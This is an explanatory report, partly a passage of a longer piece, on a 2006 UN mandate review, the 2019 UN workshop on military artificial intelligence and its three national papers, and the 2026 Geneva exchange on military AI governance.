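Participants had a harder time agreeing on which mandates to review. Governments routinely renew old mandates, and a small but firm minority argued that a renewed mandate counts as a new one. Others pointed out that this would exempt the great majority of mandates. One compared it to calling the 27-year-old peacekeeping mission in Sinai new because the Security Council had renewed it that year. To get around the dispute, the group suggested starting with old mandates that nobody had renewed, moving on to the renewed ones if there was enough trust, and leaving the newest until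 last. It also suggested postponing the most sensitive mandates, above all those on Palestine.

According to the Stanley Foundation report, the idea of working in phases developed in the conference discussions, while some of the other points had already emerged in New York. Governments did then work in phases, beginning with old mandates that they had not renewed. The conference plausibly influenced this choice, since Jan Eliasson, the Assembly's president, attended the conference. But most people with thousands of mandates and a deadline four months away would work in phases anyway.

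The Assembly lifted the spending limit at the end of June 2006 with the review unfinished, as many at Tarrytown had thought it might. Governments kept disagreeing about the review's scope and what to do with any savings, and it petered out in 2008 after they had discarded few mandates. One participant had worried that even a successful review might leave the UN with as many outdated mandates as before 10 to 15 years later. In 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres started another review.

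## What have the center's meetings said about artificial intelligence?

The center's fullest discussion of AI took place in August 2019, at a two-day workshop on "The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence" at UN headquarters in New York. The Stanley Center organized it with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and the Stimson Center, and the Swiss government paid for it. The workshop was not part of any of the numbered series.

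Participants came from governments, companies, universities and research institutes. The organizers wanted companies there because private firms were developing most of the technology, usually for civilian purposes. The 2016 roundtable on multistakeholder governance had included almost nobody from business.

The results appeared in June 2020 as UNODA's *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*. It contains a summary of the discussion, written by Melanie Sisson of the Stimson Center, and three papers from July 2019, introduced by Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire. UNODA calls the publication "a starting point for more robust dialogues". Like the rapporteurs of the Strategy for Peace briefs, Sisson doesn't attribute views to individuals.

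### What participants worried about

Sisson's summary, which also appears as the Stimson Center's *Multistakeholder Perspectives on the Potential Benefits, Risks, and Governance Options*, distinguishes between machines that help people decide and machines that act on their own. Weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement get most of the public attention. Participants identified several other risks, many of which would arise even if machines only gave advice.

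Armed forces will probably use AI to collect and present information for commanders. Sometimes AI may make the whole decision, for example when communications fail, or in cyberspace, where events can move too fast for people. Using AI this way could give commanders better control, but it could also produce systems so complex that nobody can tell whether they are working as intended. Errors could then go unnoticed, whether they came from accidents, hacking or "data poisoning" (corrupting the data a system learns from). People who can't follow how a system works may also simply trust it, which would make them less likely to catch its mistakes.

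Speed adds to the problem because leaders who want to decide faster than an opponent, or fear that the opponent will decide faster, have a reason to act quickly on whatever the machine presents and dismiss information that contradicts it. Combat could move too fast for people to understand, leaving them with less control over how destructive it becomes. Participants debated whether an attacker could use AI to corrupt command systems, including those that warn of a nuclear attack. They also noted that a malfunction would be harder to find when several AI systems work together.

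This is a plausible account of how a war could start or grow by mistake, even if no one builds a fully autonomous weapon. But Sisson gives no cases or estimates of likelihood, and most of the evidence is in the papers.

Participants worried less about individuals with AI tools than about states, because they thought individuals couldn't use the tools on a large scale. An arms race between states could waste money, as earlier ones had, and each side could see the other's program as a threat and respond in kind. Armed forces and companies were still finding out what AI was good for, so competition could push them to deploy systems before testing them properly and to hide what they were doing.

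### Benefits and the dispute over law

The group didn't want to be alarmist and thought the benefits deserved more attention. AI could do "dull, dirty, and dangerous" work, reduce the cost of logistics, and gather data in places people can't reach. Participants said it had already improved military intelligence, and that commanders could use the better information for anything from maintaining equipment to reducing harm to civilians. They also suggested that AI might help peacekeeping by communicating armed forces' capabilities and intentions more clearly.

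To get these benefits safely, participants wanted governments and companies to agree on testing methods, and governments to be more open about new military uses of AI. They also wanted engineers to learn some international relations and officials to learn how AI systems work and fail. Their most specific proposal was to include the private sector in the committees that review weapons. This would add technical knowledge, but companies might help judge products they hoped to sell. The summary doesn't discuss this conflict of interest.

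Participants disagreed over whether existing international law could cover every military use of AI. Some doubted it could, and thought that international humanitarian law, the rules on how to fight wars, might fit some uses poorly or have unintended effects. Others didn't share these doubts, but Sisson doesn't give their reasons. The group generally agreed that states would need to combine several approaches, including self-regulation, measures to build confidence between states, and agreements among governments. This left open whether any of those agreements should be a treaty.

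The workshop ended with general agreement that the UN offered useful places to continue the discussion. This was unsurprising, since the meeting was held at UN headquarters and a UN office had helped organize it.

### The American, Russian and Chinese papers

UNODA presents the three papers as US, Russian and Chinese perspectives, but none is a government's position. Paul Scharre was at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Vadim Kozyulin was at a Russian policy research center. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) is a nongovernmental organization in Beijing. Spindel attributes the Chinese paper to Wu Jinhuai, but the paper carries only the association's name.

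| | Scharre | Kozyulin | CACDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A general-purpose technology, like electricity | In military use, an improvement to known weapons | Ways to simulate, extend and expand human intelligence |
| Arms race | Unlike past races so far, but competition is dangerous | Under way, and dangerous for those who fall behind | A race over algorithms is likely |
| AI and nuclear weapons | False alarms, accidents and too much trust in machines | Threats to submarines and command systems | Hardly discussed |
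| Main proposals | Better testing, human control, limits on some uses | Exchange data on unmanned weapons | A legal framework and international cooperation |

The definitions affect what states might be able to control. If AI is like electricity, banning all of it makes no sense. Scharre compares such a ban to arms control for industrialization. He thinks states could restrict particular uses, although compliance would be hard to check because inspectors can't count software the way they count ships. Kozyulin's definition lets him borrow from existing agreements. He proposes that states publish data on new unmanned weapons, as European states already do for some conventional weapons under the Vienna Document, and give notice before demonstrating them.

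CACDA distinguishes today's AI from systems that would match or far surpass the human mind. It also quotes Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, who wanted to limit discussion to existing technology. Scharre likewise described the systems of 2019, which could do only the tasks people had programmed or trained them for. That description is now out of date, since military AI often builds on general-purpose models, as Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) note in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*.

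Scharre's point about testing also applies to more general systems. Waymo's self-driving cars had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, and the company was simulating another 10 million every day, but armed forces can't practice in a real war beforehand. A system may therefore do well in exercises and fail in combat because conditions are slightly different. Scharre fears a "race to the bottom on safety", in which states shorten their testing to get a system into service first. Workshop participants had the same concern.

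Kozyulin's most distinctive argument is that countries that fall behind in military AI may respond with some other, more destructive weapon instead of trying to catch up. His examples are Russian, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that he says can carry a warhead of up to 100 megatons against coastal cities. If he is right, a country that gains a lead in military AI could become less safe because of how its rivals react. CACDA thinks an agreement to control algorithms is unlikely given relations between the major powers.

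### Handing decisions to machines in advance

When commanders deploy an autonomous system, they give it authority to take certain actions later. Scharre calls this predelegated authority. He argues that such authority is dangerous even if the system works perfectly, because people are bad at predicting what they will want in a crisis.

Scharre's example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. US leaders had decided to attack if the Soviets shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, but they changed their minds when this happened. A machine given the earlier instruction could have carried it out. Spindel's introduction says only that US leaders changed their minds about "whether to attack the Soviet Union". It omits what matters most for Scharre's argument, that the leaders had decided beforehand and the condition for attacking had been met.

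One argument for predelegation is that an opponent may be less willing to strike if the response doesn't depend on someone's resolve. Spindel accepts that predelegation might strengthen deterrence for a time, but thinks it raises the risk of accidental nuclear use.

Scharre doesn't think that requiring a person to approve each action solves the problem either. He cites two incidents in 2003 in which the highly automated US Patriot air defense system shot down friendly aircraft and the people supervising it failed to stop it. He also cites an experiment in which participants followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building, even after the experimenters told them it was broken. Spindel cites the Patriot as an example of a machine that could fire without human interaction. Scharre's reading is more worrying, because it suggests that a human supervisor may not help much.

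Kozyulin thinks states may hand decisions over to machines without really choosing to. He quotes Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences, who would limit AI to preparing information for a commander because almost no algorithm could suit every combat situation. Kozyulin found the Russian military also reluctant to delegate decisions to AI. But weapons are shortening the time leaders have to assess a threat, and he expects this pressure to shift that assessment to machines, perhaps through what looks like a purely technical change.

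The Chinese paper says that human soldiers remain the ultimate decision makers, and that the biggest challenge is making sure they can take over at any time. It also predicts "flash wars", with hypersonic missiles and massed drones, in which fighting between machines "might be the only way out". It doesn't explain how a person could take over in a fight that is too fast for people.

Scharre borrows a solution from the stock market. US share prices fell nearly 10 percent within minutes in May 2010, in a "flash crash" caused partly by automated trading. Regulators now use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly. Armies have no such regulator, so he argues that states must build circuit breakers into their own systems. He doesn't say what these would look like or why a state would trust that its enemy's would work. Without that trust, neither side has much reason to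 slow down.

### AI and nuclear weapons

Spindel says the authors agree that AI shows promise for nuclear early warning, but the papers don't support that summary very well. CACDA's paper doesn't discuss the matter. Kozyulin warns that using AI to assess threats and respond to them would increase the risk of unintended war. Scharre says that accurate warning of surprise attacks could be stabilizing, because nobody would expect one to succeed, but he argues that such attacks are too rare to provide enough data to train a system. In the 1980s, the Soviet intelligence program RYaN looked for signs of a coming US attack in things like the amount of blood in blood banks. A modern system could make equally bad guesses and be harder to question.

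Scharre and Spindel both discuss the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was malfunctioning. Scharre fears that a future operator might trust a more complex system too much to question it. Spindel thinks AI might have flagged such a small attack as odd. She adds that a missile can arrive in as little as eight minutes, so faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. They might not use that time, however, given the pressure to act first that participants described.

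Kozyulin is more concerned with whether each side's nuclear weapons could survive an attack. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union defined strategic stability as a situation in which neither has a serious opportunity or incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Nuclear submarines contribute to this stability because they are hard to find. Fleets of unmanned vessels could make them easier to track, and AI could help smaller, more precise weapons destroy command systems. Spindel points out that these capabilities can be dangerous even if they don't work, because a government that believes its weapons are vulnerable might feel pressure to use them before losing them.

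### The UN's exchange in Geneva in 2026

According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the General Assembly first considered military artificial intelligence in 2024, five years after the workshop. That year the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect views from governments and others, which led to the United Nations' report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). In December 2025, Resolution 80/58 called for a three-day "informal exchange" about the report, which UNODA held in Geneva from June 15 to 17, 2026.

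Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls this "the first such gathering under UN auspices". That is fair if it means the first meeting that the Assembly ordered and opened to all its members. But the 2019 workshop, co-hosted by a UN office, had already brought governments and companies together at UN headquarters.

According to UNODA, the Assembly's mandate opened the Geneva meeting to all member states, international organizations, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry. Neither this meeting nor the 2019 workshop could make binding decisions, but UNODA had to give a factual summary of the Geneva meeting to the First Committee, where the Assembly deals with disarmament. The workshop's organizers had no such duty. Delegates in Geneva also stated national positions openly. NDTV quotes India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, as saying that responsibility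 for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", whereas Sisson's summary of the workshop doesn't attribute a view to any country.

Governments can also vote against a mandate. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported the 2024 resolution but opposed the next one. It objected that the text could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". The Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, and the United States did not attend the Geneva meeting. Russia had also voted no, but it attended.

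### Which questions from 2019 remain

Many of the workshop's questions were still open in Geneva. The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), set aside an hour for terminology, including the meaning of "military domain," and included questions about arms races, escalation and the limits of testing. Participants again worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgment. By then they had recent wars to discuss. Klare mentions the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran earlier in 2026.

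The agenda covered nonstate groups more than the 2019 summary had. One session, which covered biology and chemistry, included a question about how such groups might misuse AI together with other technologies. The earlier view that small actors couldn't do much harm with AI may no longer be a safe assumption.

Many participants in Geneva said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had already demanded human control over nuclear command systems in a separate resolution in 2025. According to the United Nations, nine states voted against it, including four of the largest nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom.

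The legal dispute had narrowed somewhat. The Chinese paper had asked whether the principles of humanitarian law would apply to AI weapons. In 2026 most delegations affirmed that international law does apply to military AI, as Joris and colleagues report, but delegations still disagreed about whether to add to it. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, and Russia rejected anything binding. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons that November also did not settle the question, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

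Companies played a smaller part in Geneva than the 2019 organizers had wanted. The agenda invited them to show their work, but most of the big technology firms that supply armed forces did not actively participate. Joris and colleagues, who work for human rights groups, thought the official debate largely ignored such firms. A small workshop may be better at getting the important companies to take part because its organizers can pursue particular guests.

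States still had not agreed on where to continue the discussions. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that most states wanted a new UN process, and many favored a working group open to every member. China supported a new process. Russia preferred the UN Disarmament Commission, where any state can block a result because decisions require consensus. In November 2026, the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* announced that the UN had again adopted the military AI resolution sponsored by South Korea and the Netherlands.

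UNODA helped organize both the 2019 workshop and the Geneva exchange, so ideas could have passed from one to the other, but the order of events doesn't show that they did. Attribution is harder here than with the 2005 summit drafts because seven years separate the meetings. Governments also had other places to develop the same ideas. Just Security describes an expert group on autonomous weapons, established in 2016, and a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands started in The Hague in 2023. South Korea hosted the next summit in 2024. Those two countries sponsored the Assembly's resolution, which makes the summits a more obvious source for the Geneva agenda than the workshop. A UNODA official's account of how the office wrote the agenda could show whether the 2019 papers influenced it.
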